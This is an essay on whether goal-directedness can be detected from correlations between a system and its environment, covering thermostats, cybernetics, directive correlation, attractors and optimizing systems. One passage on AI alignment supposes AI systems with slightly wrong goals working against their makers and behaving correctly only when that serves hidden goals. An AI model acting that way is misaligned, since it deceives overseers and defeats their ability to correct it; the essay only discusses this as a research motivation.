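# Goal-like correlations in physical systems and the detection of goal-directedness

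## The question and the terms it needs

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving so as to bring about some outcome. People attribute it to animals, machines and increasingly AI systems, usually after seeing them respond suitably to their circumstances and reach the same result from many starting points. Researchers in cybernetics, the philosophy of biology, physics and AI have all asked whether such patterns are enough to establish that a physical system has a goal.

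A thermostat is about the simplest case. Suppose one holds a house in a cold climate at 20 degrees Celsius, and a stranger who has never heard of thermostats receives a year of hourly readings of the furnace's heat output, the outdoor temperature and the indoor temperature. The stranger will notice that the furnace ran hard on cold days and that the indoor temperature hardly moved. Something may have been holding the room at 20 degrees, but another explanation also fits. An engineer could wire the furnace to an outdoor thermometer alone and tune it so that each degree of cold outside brings just enough extra heat to replace what the house loses. That furnace would not respond to the indoor temperature, yet the hourly record would look much the same as long as nobody left a window open.

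### Whether, and towards what

X denotes the variables of the system (here, the furnace's output) and E those of its environment (the two temperatures). Their joint distribution, P(X, E), gives the probability of every combination of values. A time series also records the order of events. The question is whether one can tell, from the joint distribution or the time series alone, that the system is goal-directed, and towards what.

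A method whose only input is P(X, E) must return the same answer for any two systems with the same P(X, E). The first half of the question is therefore whether a goal-directed system and one without a goal can have the same distribution. Sometimes a more detailed record distinguishes them, but in the hard cases no finer record helps. For example, with readings every minute instead of every hour, an observer might see that a furnace controlled by a thermostat starts each time the room falls to 19.5 degrees, while a furnace controlled by an outdoor thermometer does not.

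The answer also depends on what goal-directedness is. Two systems that behave alike in all circumstances can differ in goal-directedness if it consists in something inside them, but not if it consists in a pattern of observable behaviour. The philosopher Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, warns against confusing what makes something goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Ernest Nagel had rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's definition, on which an internal program guides every goal-directed process, partly because nobody observes the program when judging that a process has a goal. Okasha rightly finds this reason unconvincing, since watching behaviour may be the usual way to detect goal-directedness even if behaviour does not constitute it.

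Whether a system has a goal and which goal it has are separate questions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes its own question, to what extent a system pursues a goal, from that of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding which goal best explains a system's behaviour. An observer can be fairly sure that a system has a goal without knowing which one. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the course of the day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, though the benefit to them is a steady supply of oxygen. (Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely the avoidance of predators.) In an undisturbed lake, light varies together with other conditions, so a record of the plankton's depths fits several goals equally well. To tell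 these goals apart, experimenters can use lamps to vary the light independently.

Some goals are harder to separate because achieving one means achieving the other. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain margin or in under a certain number of minutes. A player who has only ever won quickly fits both descriptions. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That claim is much stronger than the example alone supports, because an observer can be certain that a player has one of two goals without knowing which.

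"Goal-like correlation" has no settled technical definition in any of these fields. Here it means a statistical dependence between a system and its environment of the kind a goal-pursuing system would produce. The term describes data and leaves open whether the system pursues a goal.

### Statistical and causal terms

MacDermott and colleagues use a toy example that illustrates most of the terms. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is on its left or its right with equal probability (the side is S), the mouse goes left or right (D), and it either gets the cheese or doesn't (T). We assume the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

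The correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. With left coded as −1 and right as 1, the correlation between S and D is 0.6. Two quantities can be related even if their correlation is zero. For example, a heat pump uses power to warm a house in winter and to cool it in summer, so its power use can depend closely on the outdoor temperature but have no correlation with it.

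The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about X in bits, where the sum is over the values x that X can take. The side the cheese is on has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. The mouse's direction also has an entropy of 1 bit to an observer who cannot see the cheese. Once the observer sees the cheese, the entropy of the direction falls to about 0.72 bits.

The difference is the mutual information, I(S; D) = H(D) − H(D | S), about 0.28 bits. This is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing the other, and it is zero only if the two are independent. It detects the heat pump's dependence on the weather, which the correlation coefficient can miss. But mutual information has no sign, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also gives 0.28 bits, though we wouldn't say the two mice have the same goal. *Semantic information,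 autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) classes such measures as syntactic information, which quantifies statistical correlation without regard to its meaning.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps predict the other: P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z). Over a year, ice on the pond is correlated with heat from the furnace, but among hours with the same outdoor temperature, the ice does not help predict the heat. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017), an essay on small artificial organisms with evolved neural networks, describes a measure that relies on the same idea. It counts the information that a network's internal states carry about the environment beyond what its sensors carry at that moment, so a simple camera scores zero even if it copies millions of bits.

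None of these quantities has a direction of cause. As Rajcic and Søgaard recall, researchers turned to causal models because probability alone could not express that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse. A causal graph supplies the direction. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with no loops. In the corridor, arrows run from S to D (the mouse smells the cheese) and from both S and D to T. The joint distribution then splits into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

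P(S, D, T) = P(S) · P(D | S) · P(T | S, D)

A graph with the arrow between S and D reversed would fit the same probabilities, since P(S) P(D | S) equals P(D) P(S | D). In that graph, the mouse's movement would determine where the cheese is.

An intervention, written do(D = left), sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. To calculate the result, one deletes the factor for that variable and leaves the others unchanged. When the mouse goes left of its own accord, it finds cheese 80% of the time, so P(T = cheese | D = left) is 0.8. When an experimenter pushes it left regardless of the smell, it finds cheese 50% of the time, so P(T = cheese | do(D = left)) is 0.5. The probabilities differ because the push stops the smell from affecting which way the mouse moves. Interventions also show which way a causal arrow points, since moving the cheese changes where the mouse goes, but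 moving the mouse doesn't change where the cheese is. Inferring a causal graph from observational data alone takes extra assumptions, such as faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only where the graph requires it.

### Three kinds of evidence

Someone can find out in three ways whether a device in the hallway is controlling the temperature. They can read the log, which contains observational data, a record of what the variables did while nobody interfered. They can open a window in January, or hold an ice cube to the device, and watch the furnace. Or they can take off the cover and find the temperature sensor, the dial set to 20, and the switch that connects them to the furnace.

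The log reveals much less than experiments on the outside of the system could. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who studies an unknown physical system, perhaps a robot that somebody else built for a purpose the theorist may not know. They give the theorist the system's policy, which is the rule, possibly random, by which its actions depend on what it has sensed. The theorist therefore knows how the system would behave under any sequence of inputs, including sequences that never occur, over any number of trials, but the stranger with the furnace log has only one sequence.

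Claims about goals often seem to need the fuller knowledge. The cybernetic theory of goals takes goal-directedness to be a property of a whole system's behaviour. The philosopher Tugby sees reasons to think that this theory requires counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. He adds that these counterfactuals are hard to state without circularity, triviality or counterexamples.

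Researchers often examine a neural network by recording its internal activity and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the environment from that activity. A successful probe shows that the activity is correlated with the fact, but Albantakis points out that this does not establish that the network uses the information. Testing whether it does requires perturbing the internal states and seeing what changes. Recording a system's internal activity therefore only adds more variables to observe, whereas tracing how its parts act on one another provides a different kind of evidence.

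Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine all three kinds in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through text mazes towards a goal square, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They then altered the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid or by swapping start and goal, and found no significant change in performance. Finally, they trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's.

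Even so, they write that there is no established method for attributing goals. They note that experiments on behaviour could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything and be free to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to each new environment. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Failure is especially hard to interpret, because an agent that never reaches the goal square may lack the goal or may just be bad at solving mazes.

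### Three test cases

It helps to try every proposed sign of goal-directedness on the same few systems.

Most definitions from cybernetics are meant to include the thermostat. However, McGregor and colleagues report that while some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, others insist that a thermostat only behaves in some ways as if it were one. They recommend studying it either way, because a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent.

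Most definitions of goal-directedness aim to exclude a ball in a bowl. The ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it returns there if pushed. Okasha, like Nagel before him, treats a marble in a bowl as a pseudo-case of goal-directedness because its behaviour follows from simple physical law. But thermostats obey physical law too, so anyone who excludes the ball needs to explain how it differs from a thermostat.

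The third system is a device that replays recorded moves, such as a wheeled toy that repeats, turn for turn, the path a real mouse took to its cheese. If the cheese is where it was during the recording, the toy's path is identical to the mouse's. The match remains perfect over a hundred trials if the cheese follows the same sequence of sides as in the recording. If the cheese is placed at random, the toy succeeds half the time, and there is zero mutual information between its direction and the cheese's location. Varied observations can therefore expose a replay, provided that nothing makes the recording and the circumstances vary together. If a hidden assistant looks at the cheese before each trial and loads a suitable recording, the correlation returns in full. One might then say that the toy and the assistant together form a goal-directed system, so whether an observer finds goal-directedness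 can depend on where they draw the system's boundary.

### Why alignment researchers want a definition

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and some of its central arguments depend on the systems having goals. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* states one of them, the Misspecified Goal argument: very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will work against their makers. This argument applies only to systems with goals, so anyone who wants to know whether it applies to a particular system needs a way to tell whether that system has them.

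There are also practical reasons to make the idea precise. *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (adamShimi, 2020) argues that many alignment proposals rely on an overseer who monitors an AI during training, and that goal-directedness is a natural property for the overseer to check. This is hard to do if the idea is vague. A 2021 literature review by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman identified five expectations that writers on the subject tend to share. The space of possible goals should be narrow enough that not everything has one. Attributing a goal to a system should help to explain and predict what it does. The system should adapt when its environment changes, take long-term consequences into account (an expectation found mostly in alignment writing), and pursue its goal efficiently. A record made under constant conditions can't show whether a system adapts to change.

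The review also distinguishes behavioural accounts of goal-directedness from internal ones. On a behavioural account, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour fits the pursuit of a goal well enough, whatever mechanism produces it. An internal account requires a certain kind of mechanism, such as one that searches possible plans for the one that scores best against some objective. The thermostat can qualify as goal-directed on a behavioural account but not on an internal one, because it doesn't perform any search.

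Behavioural accounts can be applied without knowing what a goal looks like inside a machine. But alignment researchers have a particular reason to be wary of them. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong internal goals could still behave correctly whenever that served those goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* therefore proposes tests by intervention to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise one.

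## Directive correlation between responses and circumstances

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, began with a behavioural account of purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to describe any object by its output (the changes it makes to its surroundings) and by how that output relates to its input (the outside events that change it). They deliberately ignored what is inside the object. The paper grew out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

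### Purpose as a final condition

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour in steps. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its output, and passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback from the goal, and behaviour with feedback by whether it is predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting its path, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes higher-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

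The "correlation" in this definition is a relation, not a statistical one, that holds at the end of one episode, such as a torpedo touching a ship. A single run is enough to show it. On this view, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock itself isn't purposeful because its movement has no specific final condition.

Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a bad name in science, mainly because it seemed to need causes that come after their effects. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoid this problem by using negative feedback, in which the difference between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does. That difference exists in the present, so no later event has to act on an earlier one. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled this way. A thermostat qualifies, but a furnace wired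 only to an outdoor thermometer does not, because it receives no signal about the room. At best, the furnace belongs with a frog striking at a fly. The frog aims before it moves, but strikes too fast for further signals from its eyes to correct the movement.

Ernst Mayr thought this gave feedback too large a role. Okasha reports that Mayr held that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise, and that the essential part is the mechanism that starts it. The frog's strike gives his view some support, because the 1943 classification itself counts it as purposeful.

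Requiring an internal source of energy excludes the ball in a bowl, which moves on the energy of whatever pushed it. But it can be unclear whether a system meets this requirement. The forum post *The Teleological Mechanism*, which restates the 1943 scheme for readers interested in AI alignment, raises the question of whether a plant is passive because its energy comes from the sun, or active because it runs on energy it has stored. The answer depends on where one draws the plant's boundary. The post also suggests defining purposeful behaviour physically, as whatever reduces thermodynamic entropy in the system and its outputs. This definition can't be right as it stands. If the outputs include waste heat, the second law of thermodynamics rules out such a reduction for any system, including a thermostat. If they exclude it, the definition counts a pond freezing over as purposeful behaviour.

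### Taylor's criticism and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the paper's definition as far too broad in the same journal in 1950. Almost anything that stops has reached a definite relation to something. A clock whose spring runs down just as a train leaves has reached a definite correlation in time with the departure, yet the paper uses a clock as an example of a machine without purpose. The condition that one can "interpret" the behaviour as directed to a goal does not exclude the clock, because nothing in the definition prevents somebody from interpreting it that way.

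Taylor also thought that a purpose consists of a desire for something and a belief about how to get it, and that the definition left out both. People pursue things that do not exist, as the alchemists pursued the philosopher's stone, and nobody can reach a correlation in space with an object that isn't there. He added that an agent doesn't have to watch his own behaviour to work out what his purpose is. This last remark points to a weakness in the 1943 paper, which bases the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. In the paper's example, someone who lifts a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. That may well be true, but nobody discovered it by studying only inputs and outputs, as the paper's method requires.

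In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) still maintained that purpose must be recognisable from behaviour itself if the notion is to be of any use in science. But they allowed that purpose comes in degrees and depends partly on the observer's aims, so two observers may judge the same behaviour differently. This concedes much of the complaint about breadth, since it gives up any sharp line between the torpedo and the clock.

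Rosenblueth and Wiener argued more convincingly that a machine's purpose can differ from the one its designer intended. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes a traditional contrast in which artefacts take their purpose from outside while organisms seem to have theirs intrinsically, and argues that cybernetics was one of several disciplines that modelled purpose on artefacts. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's example that someone could design a weapon which is organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to the designer's intentions, so the weapon's goal evidently depends on how it works rather than on what anyone meant it to do.

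In a rejoinder, Taylor remarked that Perry's 1917 paper, *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had already reviewed virtually the same thesis. Perry provisionally defined purposive action differently, as action the agent performs because it fits what he expects. An alchemist can expect to find the philosopher's stone whether or not it exists.

### Sommerhoff's definition

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology*, also published in 1950, addressed the difficulty about breadth differently. Sommerhoff required a match between response and circumstances that would have held across a range of cases, which excludes the single, accidental agreement between the clock and the train. He called this match directive correlation. Okasha notes that Ernest Nagel approved of Sommerhoff's aim of giving a single account for people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems.

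The definition involves three successive times. A response r and a circumstance e occur together at the middle one, and an outcome G may follow at the last. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, in respect of G, if these conditions hold:

1. At the earliest time there is a variable c that affects both e and r. Sommerhoff called it the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common".
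2. There is a set of alternative values that c could have taken, and changing c within that set changes both e and r.
3. Each value of c in the set, including the actual one, produces a matched pair of e and r. In the given conditions every matched pair causes G, and no other pair does.

Let the circumstance be e = f(c) and the response be r = h(c), and let m(e) be the only response that brings about G in circumstance e. Directive correlation then requires h(c) = m(f(c)) for every c in the set. The response must always be the right one for the circumstance, but the definition doesn't restrict the mechanism that produces it.

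The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby identify the coenetic variable with the primary disturbers in an act of regulation, the events that tend to drive the outcome away from the good ones. They give the example of a hunter who fires at a pheasant as it flies past. The way the bird arrives affects both where it will be a moment later and, through the hunter's eyes, where the gun points. Only certain combinations of the bird's position and the gun's aim bring the pheasant down, and a good hunter produces one of them however the bird arrives.

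Directive correlation requires much more than a statistical association between r and e. The second condition concerns values that c did not take on this occasion and may never take. The third concerns what pairs of r and e would cause, including pairs that never occur. Someone with a record of every shot the hunter has fired could estimate how often the gun and bird were aligned, but would still have to make assumptions about why they were.

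In the heated house, c can be the weather. A cold front raises the heat loss and also makes the thermostat run the furnace harder, and only a furnace output close to the loss keeps the room at 20 degrees. The furnace wired to the outdoor thermometer also meets the definition, with the weather again as its coenetic variable. Sommerhoff's definition therefore includes a system that would not be teleological by the 1943 paper's criteria. If the set of alternatives includes open windows, which increase the heat loss without affecting the outdoor thermometer, only the furnace controlled by the thermostat still meets the definition. Whether a system shows directive correlation thus depends on the range of disturbances considered.

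More surprisingly, the moves of the toy that replays a mouse's path to its cheese can be directively correlated with the cheese's position. Suppose the experimenter used a written list to place the cheese on the day of the recording and uses the same list again for the toy. A different list would have changed the real mouse's turns, and therefore the recording, as well as where the cheese is today. The list is therefore a coenetic variable. Counting this as directive correlation is defensible because the mouse matched its turns to the cheese's position when the recording was made, and the definition does not limit how long before the response the coenetic variable may act. But if today's list is a separate one that matches the old list by chance, changing it would move the cheese without changing the toy's path, so there is no directive correlation, even though the toy's moves and the cheese's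 positions are the same in both cases.

The ball in a bowl is harder to exclude. A push determines both how far the ball is from the centre and how strongly the slope drives it back, and the ball ends at the bottom. To exclude such cases, Nagel adopted Sommerhoff's requirement of "orthogonality", which Okasha calls somewhat obscure. The idea is that the variables must be able to take any combination of values. The ball's position and the force on it can't, because gravity and the slope fix the force at each point, so the mismatched pairs in Sommerhoff's third condition are physically impossible.

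In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues that this excludes too much. If the forces that deflect a system from its goal must be independent of the forces that restore it, every goal-directed system in working order fails the test, because such a system works by keeping those forces in balance. Nagel amended the condition to ignore any balance that the system itself produces. His example is the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. Bedau replies that the ball in the bowl then passes the test too. If someone shatters the bowl, the restoring force no longer balances whatever pushes the ball away, so this balance also depended on how the system was built.

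The cases are not quite alike, since the unhitched governor still has arms that can take any spread, whereas shattering the bowl removes the restoring force. A defender of Nagel could appeal to that difference, but the judgement would then depend on how the parts fit together and what happens when someone takes them apart, which a record of r and e does not include.

### An example with three circumstances

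Even a perfect match between r and e is not by itself a sign of a goal. For example, suppose the circumstance e is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the response r can take the same values, and the goal is reached only if r equals e. Three of the nine possible pairs succeed.

| Rule for the response | Mutual information between e and r | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| r equals e | 1.585 bits | 1 |
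| r is always one step past e (0 gives 1, 1 gives 2, 2 gives 0) | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| r equals e 80% of the time, otherwise either wrong value equally often | 0.663 bits | 0.8 |
| r is independent of e | 0 bits | 1/3 |

The figure of 1.585 is log₂ 3, the total uncertainty about e. An observer can work out the circumstance exactly from the response of either the device that always matches or the device that is always one step off. Yet the device that is always one step off never succeeds, and does worse than a device that ignores its circumstances. The noisy device carries less than half as much information but succeeds four times out of five.

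The reason is plain from the formula for success:

P(G) = Σ P(e, r) · g(e, r)

Here g(e, r) is 1 if the pair brings about the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all nine pairs. Mutual information depends only on P(e, r), so it doesn't change with g. If the goal were for r to be one step past e, the first two rows of the table would swap their chances of success but keep their mutual information. Each of the 27 rules that assign a definite response to every circumstance always succeeds under some choice of g. A correlation is therefore goal-like only relative to a map from pairs to outcomes. W. Ross Ashby seems to have had a similar idea in 1961. The index to his notebooks, under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, has an entry on its "need for goal", next to the remark that people often forget that planning must have a goal.

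Even if the record also listed whether G occurred, we could not always recover the map from it. The record of the device that always matches contains only three of the nine pairs, each followed by G. The other six might have failed, or G might have happened anyway, in which case the match achieved nothing. The device that responds at random will eventually produce all nine pairs, and we can tell from its record which of them are followed by G. So the better a system is at matching its circumstances, the less we can learn from its record about whether the matching mattered.

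### Goals missed and goals that do not exist

Defining purpose by success makes it hard to account for purposeful behavior that fails, and the 1943 paper contains two counterexamples. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. It then turns back more strongly in response to the light, overshoots further the other way, and swings ever more widely until it misses the light altogether. They compare this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth. His hand oscillates more and more as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They plainly regard both the machine and the patient as purposeful, but neither reaches the final condition that was supposed to define the purpose.

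Tugby calls this the problem of failure. If people attribute goals to a kind of system because they have seen such systems succeed, they have no basis for attributing goals that are rarely or never reached. The problem seems worse for Sommerhoff's definition, because it requires the actual pair, as well as the alternatives, to bring about the outcome. Restricting the alternatives helps in some cases. A machine that loses fast targets and hits slow ones is directively correlated with the slow ones. But no set of alternatives is suitable for a machine that always overshoots.

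Dropping the requirement of success creates a new problem, because unsuccessful behavior can fit more than one goal. Tugby repeats the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits both the hypothesis that it is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird. The device that is always one step off raises the same problem, since it might be failing at r = e or succeeding at something else.

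The usual reply is that a mouse is the cat's goal because the cat would have chased one if it had come out. I think most people would accept this about the cat, however hard it is to state in general.

 

The reply also applies to a thermostat whose furnace is too small for the house. The room never gets above 17 degrees in January, but it would reach 20 and stay there in milder weather.

Goals that nothing could satisfy are harder to explain by directive correlation. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so there are no circumstances in which any response would achieve it. The natural way to handle such goals is to place them inside the agent, as Perry did with expectation. Garson's *Function and Teleology* sets out a standard version, on which a person exercises because of a mental representation of future health. The future health itself causes nothing, and a representation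 can exist even if the thing represented never does.

This account handles the alchemist and the circle-squarer, but it no longer defines the goal by how responses fit circumstances, so nobody can identify the goal by studying that fit alone. It is also unclear which simpler systems the account covers. The thermostat's dial, set to 20, might count as representing a temperature that the room never reaches, but an amoeba has no obvious equivalent.

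### Responses to a marker

Successful systems can also mislead an observer, because they seldom respond directly to what matters to them. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of blood clotting. Clotting serves to prevent life-threatening blood loss after an injury to a vessel, and it begins when platelets, small cells in the blood, become active. An injury exposes collagen, a large protein in the vessel wall. Platelets have no receptors for the injury itself, but they respond to a small part of the collagen, repeated triplets of the amino acids glycine, proline and hydroxyproline (GPO).

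Hill and colleagues call the triplets a marker. They define x as a marker for y, for a given organism, goal and environment, if the organism directs its behaviour towards y in pursuit of the goal, x is not y, and the organism could use x to achieve the goal. x must also be either a feature of y or something separate that systematically accompanies it. Relying on markers makes sense because injuries differ in many ways, and a system that had to assess each one before acting would be slow, whereas the triplets are simple, always the same and easy for a receptor to detect.

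However, the marker can appear without the injury. GPO triplets on an atheromatous plaque (a fatty deposit in an artery) can trigger clotting where no vessel is damaged, and the clot may block the artery. Hill and colleagues classify this mistake as misidentification. Mimicry exploits the same weakness. For example, a Venus flytrap attracts flies by giving off a food-like odour.

This is a serious objection to inferring goals from correlations. The data-processing inequality implies that if injury affects the platelets only by exposing the triplets, the platelets' response cannot share more information with injury than with the triplets. A method that selects the most strongly correlated variable as the goal's object would therefore select the triplets over injury, or at best find a tie, and might lead us to conclude that clotting is about amino acids.

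One reply is that responding to a proxy is no evidence against having a goal, since goal-directed systems could hardly work without proxies. A thermostat responds to the temperature of its own sensor, so an ice cube held against the sensor can turn on the heating in a warm room. Even the feedback that ends a meal comes from a proxy. Hill and colleagues point out that food takes hours to reach the tissues that need it, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would grossly overeat. Stretching of the stomach is one of the signals that stop it in time. The "signals from the goal" in the 1943 paper likewise come from something that usually accompanies the goal.

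Sommerhoff's definition of directive correlation partly explains how to identify a goal, because it names an outcome separately from the response and its trigger. A cut, for example, is a coenetic variable, or common cause, that produces both the injury and, by exposing collagen, the clotting. The clotting suits the injury, so the bleeding stops. On an arterial plaque, clotting occurs without a wound, so the response no longer suits the circumstances. But the definition distinguishes these cases only after someone has specified that the outcome is preventing blood loss.

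Hill and colleagues take the outcome from biology. They assume that organisms have survival goals, and judge an action correct or mistaken by whether it is effective in the environment. They argue that a physical description of the markers would not be enough. A variant of the GPO triplets with a very different structure might start clotting just as reliably, while a slightly different variant might make the response fatal. Experience can also create new markers. In classical conditioning, repeated pairing with food turns a neutral stimulus into a signal for food, so an animal's behaviour comes to depend on something new while its goal stays the same.

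The premise about survival is reasonable for platelets, but it can't be used to identify an outcome for a torpedo or a thermostat. Even with organisms, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the goal. Wright took constant light to be the goal of his plankton, but by the reasoning of Hill and colleagues, light would only be a marker, and the goal would be whatever benefit the plankton get from moving.

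## Goals as end states reached from many starting points

A match between a system's responses and its circumstances points to a goal only once someone has specified the outcome. Another approach infers the outcome from the behaviour itself. If a system starts in many different states and keeps ending in the same one, that end state is an obvious candidate for its goal. Across many runs, the end states then vary less than the starting states.

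### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that what marks a system as goal-directed is plasticity, meaning that it moves towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Nagel, as Bedau describes his account, distinguished plasticity from persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever would otherwise keep it from the goal. Bedau's example is the blood of mammals, which is about 90% water. If an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, so the water content returns to about 90% whether it has risen or fallen.

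Reaching an end state from many starting points is weak evidence of a goal. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) point out that on a line or a plane, even a random walk eventually reaches the goal from any starting point. They therefore measure how a system gets there. They define persistence as how much more likely the system is to move towards the goal than away from it, compared with chance. They define plasticity as how much longer the path gets the farther away the system starts, compared with the path of something that heads straight for the goal. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. However, they take the position of the goal as given in both measures, and they do not claim that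 any score makes a system goal-directed.

The toy that replays a mouse's path is neither plastic nor persistent. If someone sets it down ten centimetres to the left, it finishes ten centimetres to the left of the cheese, even when its moves are directively correlated with the cheese's position. Babcock and McShea make a similar point in *Agency as Internal Control* about dung beetles, which carry off their dung so that other beetles cannot steal it. A beetle whose every step was programmed in advance might never recover from a single knock. Real beetles steer by polarised light in the sky, and they could not find their way from the pile when experimenters fitted them with headshields.

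Dung beetles are a problem for the idea that goals show up as convergence. Their goal is to get away from the dung pile, so beetles that leave it in different directions start together and finish far apart. An observer could still find convergence by recording only whether each beetle is near the pile, but would have to suspect the goal already to choose that variable.

### Goals as attractors

Dynamical systems theory offers a more exact version of the idea. A system's state space contains every state it could be in, and a rule F takes each state to the next: x(t+1) = F(x(t)). An attractor, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* defines it, is a region of state space that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller region of the same kind. For a pendulum slowed by friction, it is the state of hanging motionless. The basin of attraction of an attractor A is the set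 of all states that lead to it:

B(A) = {x : Fᵗ(x) approaches A as t grows}

Here Fᵗ means F applied t times. A perturbation moves the system from x to x + δ. If x + δ is still in the basin, the system returns to A. Otherwise it ends up somewhere else. In this picture, plasticity and persistence are nearly the same property, because a system pushed into a new state behaves just like one that started there.

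*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2023) defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A system is far from equilibrium if a flow of energy or matter keeps it going, as in a living cell. Heylighen argues that this definition explains the features by which earlier writers tried to recognise goals, including plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and equifinality (reaching the same final state from different initial ones). He also argues that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, which he takes as an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems and the origin of life.

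An attractor that a system can never leave is a poor model of most animal goals. A hungry animal looks for food, eats, and then does something else. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat goals as transient attractors and tie them to how an organism maintains itself.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint, who writes on AI alignment, reached a similar definition by asking what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team building a house. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) calls something an optimizing system if it tends to evolve from any state in a broad basin towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The system must be physically closed, meaning that it includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is being optimized.

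Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves it a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program can still arrive at √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The basin of the program he prints is smaller than Flint thinks. He includes every number the computer can represent, but overwriting the guess with −1 sends it to −√2, where the function is equally low. A guess of zero stays at zero, because the slope there is flat, and beyond about 22.4 in either direction each step overshoots by more than the last. This mistake doesn't invalidate his definition, but it suggests that basins are easy to misjudge, even when the code is only eight lines long and fully visible.

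Flint's example of an optimizing system is a house being built by workers sealed in a chamber with their materials, food and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a few walls overnight, the builders put them up again in the morning. Rolling billiard balls and an orbiting satellite are not optimizing systems, because they don't correct for disturbances. Moving one ball while the others are still rolling changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite that someone nudges stays in its new orbit.

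Whether a system converges in this way always depends on which variables an observer tracks, because the closed chamber as a whole becomes more disordered while the house is being built.

Flint compares optimizing systems by three measures. Robustness is the range of perturbations a system can absorb. A tree, for example, can grow back from a stump. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part being optimized. A robot moving a vase is easy to divide this way, but a tree is not. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could turn the system into an equally good optimizer with a different target. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but a microscopic change generally can't make a ball roll to a different part of its valley.

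### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl has an attractor at the bottom and a basin as wide as the rim. It is therefore both plastic and persistent, and Flint explicitly counts it as an optimizing system. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the "equilibrium problem."

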